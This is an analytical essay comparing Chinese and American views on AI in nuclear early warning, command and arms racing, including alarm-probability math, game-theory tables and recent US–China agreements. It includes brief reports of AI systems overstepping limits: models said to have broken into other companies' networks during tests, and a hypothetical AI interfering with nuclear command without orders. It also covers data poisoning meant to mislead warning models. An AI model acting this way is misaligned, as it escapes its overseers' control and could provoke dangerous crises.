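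Air Force and Space Force officials hope AI will speed up decisions and help orders arrive quickly and securely, but they rule out letting a machine alone decide to use nuclear weapons, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025) described nuclear command as the one area still off-limits to the American military's experiments with AI. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) calls existing early-warning systems semi-automated and discusses using AI to improve how they process, verify and present information. None of this suggests that Washington is planning for 90 seconds, although secret plans might differ.

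### Launch on warning

Fast decisions matter most to a country that plans to launch on warning. Infrared satellites would detect the heat of the enemy's rising rockets, and radars would pick up the warheads later in their flight. Officers would then judge whether the attack was real. The leadership would have to order a launch in time for crews to fire before the warheads landed, and nobody could call the missiles back once they were fired.

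China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first doesn't clearly rule out launching on warning of an attack, since its missiles would leave only after the enemy's. But if the warning were false, China would start a nuclear war while believing it was retaliating.

Jia and Wang considered launch on warning unnecessary for a country with a reliable second strike, and added that forgoing it avoids further shortening the time to decide. China has nonetheless built much of the necessary equipment. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom cite the Pentagon's 2025 assessment that China has several large radar stations and infrared satellites for detecting intercontinental missiles. According to the assessment, these would let China fire back before the first warhead exploded, which the Pentagon calls an "early warning counterstrike".

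Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, notes that the Chinese government's November 2025 white paper lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities China is building. According to Richter and Tom, a 2020 textbook from the PLA's National Defense University treats rapid response and keeping land-based missiles on high alert as prerequisites for developing the nuclear force, and contains very little about false alarms. Early-warning sensors alone don't prove that China intends to launch on warning, because they would also help it move launchers or protect its leaders. Together with the textbook, though, they suggest that some Chinese planners are less confident than Jia and Wang that the nuclear force would survive.

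At present China could fire few missiles this way, because it is thought to store nearly all its warheads separately from their launchers. Kristensen and colleagues add that Xi's purge of officers, including leaders of the missile force, makes the party unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times. The Pentagon expects China to keep many of its warheads at higher readiness by 2030. Even before then, China could fit warheads to missiles during a crisis, so the danger of a mistaken launch would rise when leaders were most inclined to believe a warning.

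China's chain of command also favours speed. According to a study Saalman cites, nuclear orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint command that would run a conventional campaign. This saves time but removes a level at which an officer might question the order.

### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, which works out at about one attack every 274 years. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the days without one, or about once every three years. If *p* is the chance of an attack that day, the chance that an alarm is real is:

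0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*))

With *p* at 1 in 100,000, about 1% of alarms would be real. Over ten million days, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Warning system and circumstances | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| One sensor on an ordinary day | 1% |
| A sensor that detects 99.9% of attacks | 1% |
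| A sensor with a tenth as many false alarms | 9% |
| Two independent sensors that must both raise the alarm | 91% |
| Two sensors, where the second repeats one in ten of the first's false alarms | 9% |
| One sensor on a day when the chance of attack is 1 in 100 | 91% |

Detecting more attacks hardly makes an alarm more believable, because nearly all alarms occur when there is no attack. Reducing false alarms helps much more. Yet a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which Richter and Tom cite, found that the writers were mainly trying to avoid missing attacks, unlike American military analysts. That priority makes sense for a country that fears losing a small force in one strike, but it does little to prevent a mistaken launch.

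The American military requires two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before it retaliates, a rule called dual phenomenology. In the example, the rule raises the chance that an alarm is real from 1% to 91%, while the share of attacks missed rises only from 1% to 2%. China has the radars and satellites to follow the same rule, but Richter and Tom think it probably doesn't. Researchers linked to the PLA are using machine learning to combine readings from several sensors into a single result. This can reduce noise and keep the system working if one sensor fails. But an officer who sees only the combined result may not know whether the satellite and the radar each detected missiles. If an error in one reading can affect the other, much of the benefit of having two sensors is lost.

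Richter and Tom also point out that a Chinese military publication praised a research director in the missile force for removing security measures that slowed command. But Chinese engineers take false alarms seriously. Researchers at the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes them in infrared satellites and how to suppress them.

In 2021 a writer in *PLA Daily* used false alarms from 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. In 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show a Soviet attack. In 1983 sunlight reflected from clouds triggered a false warning of American missiles from a Soviet satellite, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to believe the warning.

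China would keep secret any rules it has for confirming an attack, so their absence from technical journals is weak evidence that it has none. Richter and Tom themselves say this is difficult to judge with high confidence.

An alarm is more likely to be right during a crisis, as the last row of the table shows, but leaders may misjudge how likely an attack is. If the real chance of an attack that day is 1 in 10,000 and a leader thinks it is 1 in 100, an alarm with a 9% chance of being right will seem to have a 91% chance.

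### What AI might add to a warning system

Many of the Chinese experts whose arguments Jamestown collected in 2025 hope AI will reduce these errors. Commanders may receive more information about an enemy's actions than they can absorb. AI could sort the data, improve its quality and separate real warnings from false ones, giving commanders more time to respond. It could also suggest responses.

Saalman found similar optimism elsewhere. In 2018 Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance can give leaders more credible information when nuclear powers distrust each other and struggle to guess each other's intentions. In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University expected that more reliable warning systems would reduce misjudgement.

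The main objection is that AI learns from examples, and nobody has data from a large nuclear attack. One Chinese observer in the Jamestown collection expects the shortage of good training data to make models unreliable in nuclear weapons systems. The American analyst Paul Scharre makes the same point in Breaking Defense, noting that self-driving cars still crash on highways despite abundant data. Engineers can train and test a model on simulated attacks, but they can't be sure its error rate in a real crisis will match the one they measured.

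Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect AI to overwhelm decision-makers with information, the opposite of what the Chinese optimists hope. AI could reduce the load by discarding irrelevant radar readings, or add to it by producing a new assessment every few seconds.

An enemy might also deceive the system. Chinese authors worry about data poisoning, in which an opponent reveals or hides information so that a model reaches the wrong conclusion. They also worry about deepfakes, such as a fabricated recording of a senior leader leaked to a foreign intelligence agency. A fake recording of an American general preparing an attack might convince Chinese leaders that the chance of attack had risen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. They would then be much more likely to believe the next false alarm.

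If an AI model quickly produced five ways to retaliate against a reported attack, a leader under pressure might spend the remaining minutes comparing them instead of asking whether the attack was real. According to *Al Bayan*, researchers at two Chinese military institutes warned in a 2026 study that AI might amplify false or misleading data during a crisis and push commanders into disastrous decisions.

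### Cyberattacks and missiles with unknown payloads

A leader might also have to interpret a cyberattack on the nuclear forces. AI can search a network for weaknesses and help malicious software rewrite its own code to avoid detection. Analysts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, whom Jamestown cites, argued in 2021 that an attack could "paralyze" nuclear weapons systems so quickly that it increased the pressure to use them. If screens went dark in a missile command centre, a government that planned to launch on warning might have only minutes to work out whether the cause was a fault, criminals or the start of an American first strike.

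Some of these fears come from past American operations. Chinese experts point to efforts under presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama to sabotage North Korea's nuclear weapons programme with cyberattacks. They also think terrorists or other third parties could use AI to turn nuclear powers against each other.

Experts in an unofficial US-China dialogue also warned that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The system might have acted without orders from any government. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, notes that software from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic has unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during internal tests. Those networks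 had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but a government that traced such an intrusion to an American company might well suspect Washington.

AI would also help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Some Chinese authors expect a continuing race in which each side looks for weaknesses in the other's nuclear systems while repairing its own. Even if the defenders usually won, leaders would have to wonder whether their own defenders had missed a flaw.

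In 2022 a Chinese expert wrote in the newspaper *Global Times* that it is virtually impossible to tell whether a Tomahawk cruise missile in flight carries a nuclear or conventional warhead. The expert thought this might make countries consider using nuclear weapons pre-emptively. AI can help track such a missile, but tracking doesn't reveal the type of warhead.

### The Chinese ship

An American intelligence error in 2026 showed how AI can contribute to a confrontation without controlling any weapon. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes how a false intelligence report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to stop the ship.

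An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce the report, according to Biddle. The report misidentified the cargo. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) adds that American forces were preparing to board the vessel and officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation.

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources. It is also unclear how much of the error came from the model and how much from the analyst. Biddle argues that the incident could have led to human extinction, but that outcome is far removed from a boarding that never took place. Still, forcibly boarding a Chinese ship on false grounds could have caused a serious crisis between two nuclear powers.

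The rule that a human must make the decision would not have prevented this error, because an analyst used the model and other people read the report and planned the operation. Someone found the error in time to stop the boarding. If AI had also shortened the planning from days to minutes, the boarding party might have arrived before anyone found the error.

### Whether AI can replace commanders

PLA writers mostly insist that AI can't replace human commanders. In *PLA Daily*, they describe it as an assistant that processes information and drafts options while the commander makes the final decision. They accept that commanders can delegate limited tasks to machines as long as the commanders can still intervene. A 2025 article argued that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war.

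Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for phrases such as "the commander decides". The number of articles explicitly giving a human final authority over operations that use AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number about AI rose from 967 to 2,513. Articles insisting on human authority therefore increased only somewhat faster than coverage of AI, from the equivalent of 4.7% of that coverage to 6.1%. Lim treats the articles as evidence of the PLA's public commitments as an institution, since they can't show what individual officers believe.

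Some Chinese authors have made stronger claims about what AI can do. Yuan Yi wrote in the newspaper *Guangming Daily* in 2016 that AlphaGo's success showed computers could imitate intuition and inspiration, and that AI might transform command. Jia and Wang criticise this argument for generalising from one famous case. They accept that AI could take part in battlefield decisions or even lead them. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while disputes between great powers often have neither, and some of what matters in them can't be turned into data.

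Jia and Wang do think AI can help leaders assess intelligence and avoid misperceptions. They cite an experiment in which Dong Qingling, a professor in Beijing, trained a neural network to predict terrorist attacks in India from 2010 to 2016. Its predictions broadly matched events. But terrorist attacks in India are frequent enough to provide plenty of examples, and nuclear attacks are not.

Keeping a human in charge is also a weaker safeguard if the human depends on AI to understand what is happening. *Al Bayan* quotes Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology in California, as warning that although no country has handed its launch button to AI, AI now shapes all the information and analysis behind a decision to launch. To reject a machine's assessment, a commander needs other evidence, time to examine it and enough experience to trust their own judgement.

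The PLA has been losing experienced commanders. In January 2026 China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim calls them the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience, and argues that Xi hopes AI will make up for commanders he doesn't trust. This is plausible, but the PLA was pursuing AI long before the latest purges and has other reasons to want it. The purges would affect a nuclear crisis more directly, because the Central Military Commission controls China's nuclear weapons. When Lim wrote in August 2026, its only remaining members were Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field.

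## Arms racing and what Chinese writers recommend

China and the United States could both make a mistaken launch less likely by slowing their systems down, but neither wants to be slower than the other in a war. Political scientists call this kind of problem a security dilemma. One country takes a step to protect itself, which makes its rival less safe. The rival responds, and both end up spending more without being safer.

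### Why software makes the dilemma worse

Satellites can photograph a missile silo and inspectors can count the missiles inside it, but software is much easier to hide. Two drones can look identical even if one only takes photographs and the other chooses its own targets, and an engineer could turn the first into the second overnight by copying a file.

In *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (2025), Ding Yi of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University explain why inspections would be difficult. They write that arms inspectors have experience with nuclear materials, test sites and launchers, while military AI can run in ordinary data centres. Its makers update it constantly, and even an inspector with full access might not understand how it would behave. They also suggest that AI may conceal its abilities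 because engineers design it to be robust. That point is weaker, since robustness is the ability to keep working in unfamiliar conditions, which doesn't make a system deceptive.

Even if inspectors could work out what a system can do, they might not know what it is for. A drone that watches a border can also attack across it. Ding and Jiang point out that missile defences, which seem defensive, may also support launch on warning.

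Uncertainty about a rival's strength can add a lot to an arms race, even when neither country wants superiority. Suppose two countries each start with 100 units of military AI and take turns building enough to match the most the other might have. If the true figure could be 10% above the estimate, after four turns the last country to build has about 146 units. If it could be 50% above, that country has about 506. Chinese experts' tendency to overestimate American military AI would push the numbers up in the same way.

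### Ding and Jiang's case against American military AI

Ding and Jiang argue that American military AI harms both crisis stability and arms-race stability. They list signs, by stage of the OODA loop, that AI is spreading from conventional forces into nuclear ones. For observation, they cite a 2018 Reuters report on a secret Pentagon programme to find hidden nuclear missiles, and research on RQ-170 stealth drones that drop sensors to help map the movements of mobile launchers. For decisions, they cite American exercises that used AI to predict the next moves of submarines and missiles that might carry nuclear warheads.

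Some of their other examples have little to do with AI. One is an upgrade that added modern data storage to an American nuclear command system, and another is new warhead components that time detonation more precisely. They also say an uncrewed B-21 bomber might one day carry out a nuclear strike, but their only argument is that nobody can rule it out. These examples are better evidence that the United States is modernising its nuclear forces than that AI is taking them over.

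One of the two ways they think a crisis could turn nuclear is a deliberate American first strike, which they fear AI will make more tempting. They offer only modest evidence that AI strengthens missile defence. They cite Pathfinder, an American system that applies machine learning to radar data from the far north. It had shown that it could track small drones, but tracking bombers and cruise missiles was still a goal, and none of these are intercontinental ballistic missiles.

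The other way is through officers who trust machines too much. Washington promises to keep a human in the loop, but Ding and Jiang doubt that the human would exercise much judgement. They report that a team at Carnegie Mellon University, working with the American military, cut the time needed for a decision from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds, though they don't say that it was a nuclear decision. They add that people forgive betrayal by a machine more easily than betrayal by a person, accept a machine's output uncritically, and assume that safety checks from an old system still exist in the new one. Israeli operators of Lavender, an AI program that picked out suspected militants in Gaza, said they did little more than approve its choices.

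A nuclear launch would involve more senior people and much higher stakes than one of those strikes, so leaders would have more reason to question the machine, though they might have only minutes to do so.

Ding and Jiang also argue that American developers who regard China as hostile might build that assumption into their software, which would then be more likely to recommend an attack. The same bias could arise in China. Ding and Jiang's own article says that Washington uses AI to preserve its "hegemony", and a Chinese model trained on articles like it might classify routine American exercises as preparations for war.

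They describe three effects on the arms race. First, China responds to American advances, for example with harder-to-find missiles. Second, private companies now develop much of the technology, so more parties have to agree on any limits. Companies that sell in large volumes to cut costs also spread the technology. Third, secrecy increases each country's fears. Drawing on Li Bin's work, they argue that states arm against the threats they perceive, which may be larger than the real ones.

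Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, is more optimistic about agreements. It argues that an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years, because armed forces are slow to absorb AI and their pace matters more than the speed at which AI improves. The PLA's trouble with paper records and incompatible systems supports this argument. The institute also sees an advantage in commercial involvement, because companies' testing methods are already partly public and governments can refer to them without revealing secret programmes. That helps less with the systems that worry Ding and Jiang most, such as software for finding missile launchers, since a government would probably keep the tests for those secret.

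### What the leader might gain and the loser might do

Huang Zhong warns that if two countries have roughly equal nuclear forces, the one that leads in AI could use nuclear threats to win concessions on major disputes. This is one reason a country might want to win the AI race. Because the American nuclear force is larger than China's, an American lead in AI would be more dangerous to China than Huang's example suggests, while a Chinese lead would give China much less power to make threats.

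Huang gives Russia as an example of a losing country that might turn to tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Its conventional forces have declined relative to the West's, and it struggles to match Western AI. Huang thinks an opponent might hesitate to attack Russia's tactical weapons because the two armies would be close together, occupied territory would be hard to govern, and both sides would still have strategic weapons.

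This argument is a problem for anyone who hopes AI will help China offset American power. If it did, the United States would be the country facing defeat in the western Pacific, and it has not promised to refrain from using nuclear weapons first. Perry World House quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, as saying in August 2026 that the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation. Tong Zhao finds that American strategists expect China to be the one threatening nuclear escalation to avoid a conventional defeat. Each side can therefore portray the other as likely to escalate out of desperation if it is losing.

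Huang also thinks uncrewed vehicles might make confrontations more frequent but less serious. The 2001 collision of an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter, which killed the Chinese pilot, caused a far bigger crisis than China's seizure of an American underwater drone in 2016. Huang therefore expects Washington to send more uncrewed ships and aircraft into the South and East China Seas.

### Two ways to describe the race

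Whether restraint makes sense depends on what each country would gain by racing alone. The two tables below illustrate this with hypothetical scores for each outcome, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with China's score first.

In the first table, racing is best whatever the rival does:

| | United States restrains itself | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| **China restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
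| **China races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the United States holds back, China scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the United States races, China scores 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The United States faces the same payoffs, so in this prisoner's dilemma both countries race and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

In the second table, restraint is best if the rival also restrains itself:

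| | United States restrains itself | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| **China restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **China races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here, neither country wants to race alone, but each will race if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

Several Chinese claims imply the outcomes in the first table. If the leader in AI can force concessions with nuclear threats, as Huang argues, a country gains a great deal by racing while its rival holds back. If a country that falls behind might never catch up, as Hu Xiaofeng warns, holding back while the rival races is disastrous. The idea that China has a brief window to overtake the United States also makes restraint look like a wasted opportunity.

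Other claims fit the second table better. Jia and Wang expect both countries to lose a war in which each can cripple the other's network, so neither would gain much from being ahead. Ding and Jiang write that both countries have an interest in preventing a catastrophe caused by military AI. But they also say that the United States wants absolute military superiority, which means it would race whatever China did. If China prefers mutual restraint but believes the United States will race regardless, it should race too, since it would score 2 instead of 1. An outside observer therefore couldn't tell from China's racing which table its leaders had in mind.

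In the second table, trust determines the choice. Suppose China thinks the chance that the United States will restrain itself is *p*, and treat the scores as amounts instead of ranks. China's expected scores are then:

Restraint: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

Racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is better only if *p* is more than 1/2. If China could lose its second-strike capability by restraining itself alone, that outcome might be worth −5 instead of 1, and *p* would have to be more than 7/8. If a safer nuclear force raised that value to 1.5, *p* would only have to be more than 1/3, so China could restrain itself with less confidence that its rival would do the same.

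Cooperation is also possible in the first table if the countries face the same choice every year and can catch cheating. Over ten years of mutual restraint, each would score 30. A country that cheated would score 4 a year until its rival noticed, then 2 a year once both were racing. It would total only 22 if the rival noticed after one year, but 32 if the rival took six. Because software is difficult to inspect, cheating can go unnoticed for longer, which makes it more likely to be worthwhile.

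### Building up while asking for rules

Ding and Jiang recommend that China build up its own intelligentized forces, promote international rules, and work with the United States.

The military programme calls for better chips, data storage and algorithms, and for new theories of war that would help China "overtake on the curve". AI should also improve China's early warning and command systems. Ding and Jiang, like other Chinese optimists, expect these improvements to reduce the risk of a mistake.

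The international rules would keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and set standards for how crews operate military AI. Ding and Jiang also suggest that China urge all nuclear powers to give up launch on warning. They propose that China and the United States jointly promise to test weapons strictly and avoid immature technology. The two countries would also improve their crisis hotline, give advance notice of sensitive operations, and agree not to try to deceive the AI in each other's nuclear systems.

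A country can arm and negotiate at the same time without contradiction. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new American missiles in Europe while offering Moscow talks on limiting such weapons, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate the whole class. The second table gives another reason to do both, since a more secure China would need less trust to show restraint. Harder-to-find missiles and more reliable warning systems could both help.

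Other parts of the programme undercut the rules. Ding and Jiang describe China's progress in anti-submarine warfare, jamming and laser weapons as a way to weaken the surveillance, command networks and strike capability behind American nuclear forces. An American planner would see this as the same threat to a second strike that Ding and Jiang accuse Washington of posing. They also count better American warning and missile defence among the causes of instability, while treating better Chinese warning as stabilising. The call to abandon launch on warning conflicts with the early-warning counterstrike capability that the Pentagon says China is building.

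NATO had specific missiles to trade, whereas Ding and Jiang name only launch on warning as something China should give up in return for American restraint. Their combination is consistent in principle, but offering so little would make it hard to persuade Washington to accept it.

### How each side sees the other

This double standard is common in both countries. Li Bin observes in his essay for Brookings that Chinese and American experts are very sensitive to changes in the other country's policies and technology, but less sensitive to changes in their own.

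In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao examines where these differences come from. Mainstream Chinese analysts judge how aggressive a country's nuclear strategy is by whether it would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. By those standards they consider the United States aggressive, because it keeps the option of striking first and openly plans for "damage limitation", which means reducing the harm an enemy's retaliation could do.

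American officials see damage limitation as a sensible use of superior forces and deny that they are preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. They worry that China has expanded its arsenal without explaining why and might use nuclear weapons first. Software that finds Chinese launchers could therefore look prudent to Washington, while Beijing could see it as preparation for a disarming strike. Each government believes it is only responding to the other. In terms of the tables, each may think that it would accept mutual restraint but its rival would not.

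Signals of restraint can also fail. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation with teams from both countries. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A single exercise can't show how often this happens, but these teams misread each other even though they faced no real missiles.

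Tiedens (2026), in *Risks of Racing*, finds that Chinese and Russian perceptions of threat change relatively little in response to American policy, because of domestic factors and long-standing distrust. If this is right, American restraint would do little to make China more trusting, at least at first. An American build-up would also alarm China less than many people fear, because China already expects the worst.

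Zhao thinks that formal arms control is unlikely soon and that more depends on whether both governments match their policies to their stated aim of preventing nuclear war.

### What the governments have agreed

China set out its official position on military AI in a December 2021 paper for a UN conference on conventional weapons. China warned that military AI could lead to miscalculation, escalate conflicts and damage strategic stability. It asked governments to regulate military AI according to its risks and avoid immature technology that might have serious consequences. In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

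In September 2026, shortly before Xi visited the White House, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the two teams had constructive exchanges during consultations on economic and trade issues, so the talks began among trade and finance officials rather than military commanders.

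Xi and President Donald Trump then agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither announcement defines an incident. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the agreement has no means of enforcement or verification and does not limit either country's AI. She regards it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes misunderstandings less likely, rather than arms control.

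A few days before the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said the two countries expected to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump, however, had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). During the summit, he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported.

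After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The word "major" could exclude a drone strike or a cyberattack, and an officer who approves a machine's choice in two seconds would still count as involved.

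The leaders also use the term "strategic stability", but more broadly than arms-control specialists do. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a news report, quotes China's ambassador, Xie Feng, as saying that Xi and Trump had agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Xie then spoke of cooperation in trade, technology and culture. He was using the term in the holistic sense that Li describes, which does not commit either country to anything about missiles.

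Experts outside government have made more specific proposals. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, an American and a Chinese author each suggest steps the two countries could take. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese author, Jiang, who is also Ding's co-author, wants explicit bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. That would address the main gap in the November agreement. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure.

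Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive software mistook suspicious activity for an attack and retaliated, its government could use the hotline to explain that nobody had ordered the response. But Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the spy-balloon incident of February 2023. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. A hotline for incidents that unfold in minutes would work only if the officers answering it could speak before their leaders had agreed on a response. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

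### Are the calls for restraint tactical?

Ding and Jiang give some support to the sceptical view that China wants rules mainly to slow down a stronger rival. They write that China should gain influence over international rules to stop the United States from using AI to seek absolute military superiority, and in the same article they urge China to catch up. Huang notes that in 2018 China was among 26 countries that favoured international rules against using intelligent weapons, while the United States and several other powers rejected such rules. A ban on use alone would still let China develop these weapons.

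Zhao (2024) reports in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* that Chinese officials increasingly insist on stabilising political relations before dealing with nuclear issues. A sceptic could see this as a way to delay nuclear talks while China fills its missile silos.

But a weaker country can sincerely want restraint because it expects to lose an unrestrained race. The proposed rules would also bind China. A ban on launch on warning would take away a capability in which it has invested heavily. Jiang has made similar proposals in a Chinese journal as well as to an American audience, so they are not meant only for foreigners. China also long protected a small nuclear force by hiding its size, so it has good reason to be wary of inspections while relations are poor.

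The United States also combines rules with competition. Bessent has praised the agreement on human control while saying that American laboratories must keep their lead. In the week of the summit, the US government tightened its controls on advanced chips.

Self-interest and sincerity are therefore hard to separate in either country, and what each gives up is better evidence of sincerity than what it proposes. China would give up almost nothing by setting up the incident channel, but answering it during a crisis, before Xi had approved a response, would be a real concession.

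## How Chinese and US writers compare

American writers on AI and nuclear weapons are about as divided as Chinese ones. Some think better sensors are making nuclear forces easier to find, and others worry more about leaders who trust machines too much. The two countries' writers differ more over who is causing the danger and what to do about it. They also read each other, so an argument that appears in both languages may come from a single source.

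### The American case that arsenals are becoming vulnerable

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, political scientists at Georgetown University and Dartmouth College, made a much-cited version of this case in 2017. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), a summary of their longer journal article, they write that countries protect nuclear weapons by hardening them in silos and bunkers, hiding them, and building many of them. They argue that accurate missiles have made hardening less effective, better sensors have made weapons harder to hide, and cuts since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to destroy.

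According to their evidence on accuracy, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. An attacker aiming one warhead at each of 200 silos would have destroyed about 18 in 1985 and 180 in 2017. With two warheads per silo, the totals rise to about 34 and 198, assuming each warhead succeeds or fails independently.

Hidden weapons are harder to target. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press concede that this is still a major challenge, but they point to better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and data processing. They mention AI as only one of several advances that add to the effect of accuracy and sensing, so most of their argument does not depend on it.

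Their analysis so far resembles that of Chinese authors such as Cai, but their advice is very different. They think the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces could deter a conflict, discourage the enemy from escalating, and protect the United States if war came. They accept that this ability might cause an arms race, but consider one nearly inevitable because Washington will improve its sensors and conventional weapons anyway. A Chinese reader could reasonably take this as confirmation that influential Americans want the ability China fears.

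Lieber and Press also warn against further nuclear cuts, since a smaller arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets while the non-nuclear forces that can hit them keep growing. The same reasoning would justify China's build-up. By 2023, in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, they counted China as a leading nuclear power alongside the United States and Russia.

Their 2017 article drew a response from Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas in the same journal, in an exchange titled *New Era or New Error?* (2019). According to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, optimists also argue that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because an attacker would still have to accept some chance of retaliation.

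In *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* ("The international security challenges of artificial intelligence and their governance"), a Chinese literature review, Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues (2023) summarise a 2018 RAND report on AI by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn. According to their summary, if AI helped an attacker find and strike retaliatory forces, a country that relied on those forces might feel it had to fire first or accept defeat. Zhu and colleagues also describe a more hopeful view among experts in this debate, that better intelligence could make both threats and reassurances more credible and so reduce the risk of war.

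James Johnson, then at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in the US, was more pessimistic. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* (2020), he argues that AI alone is unlikely to transform the nuclear balance but will make existing conventional weapons more destabilising by speeding up war. He compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms helped wipe a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes. No authority can impose automatic safeguards on countries at war, as financial regulators can on a market.

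Johnson thinks Chinese and American strategists are overconfident about different things. Chinese analysts trust that China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first will keep a conventional war from turning nuclear. American analysts worry more about that escalation but less about controlling a nuclear war once it has begun. In a crisis, he writes, Washington might therefore overestimate the chance that China would use nuclear weapons and underestimate how heavily it would retaliate.

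### More recent American views

Michael Horowitz, who directs Perry World House and worked on emerging military capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, is less convinced that AI will expose nuclear forces. Like Jia and Wang, he doubts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that an attacker could find and destroy every mobile launcher. Underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly. Chinese submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, but tracking them even there would take so many sensors that the attacker would need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

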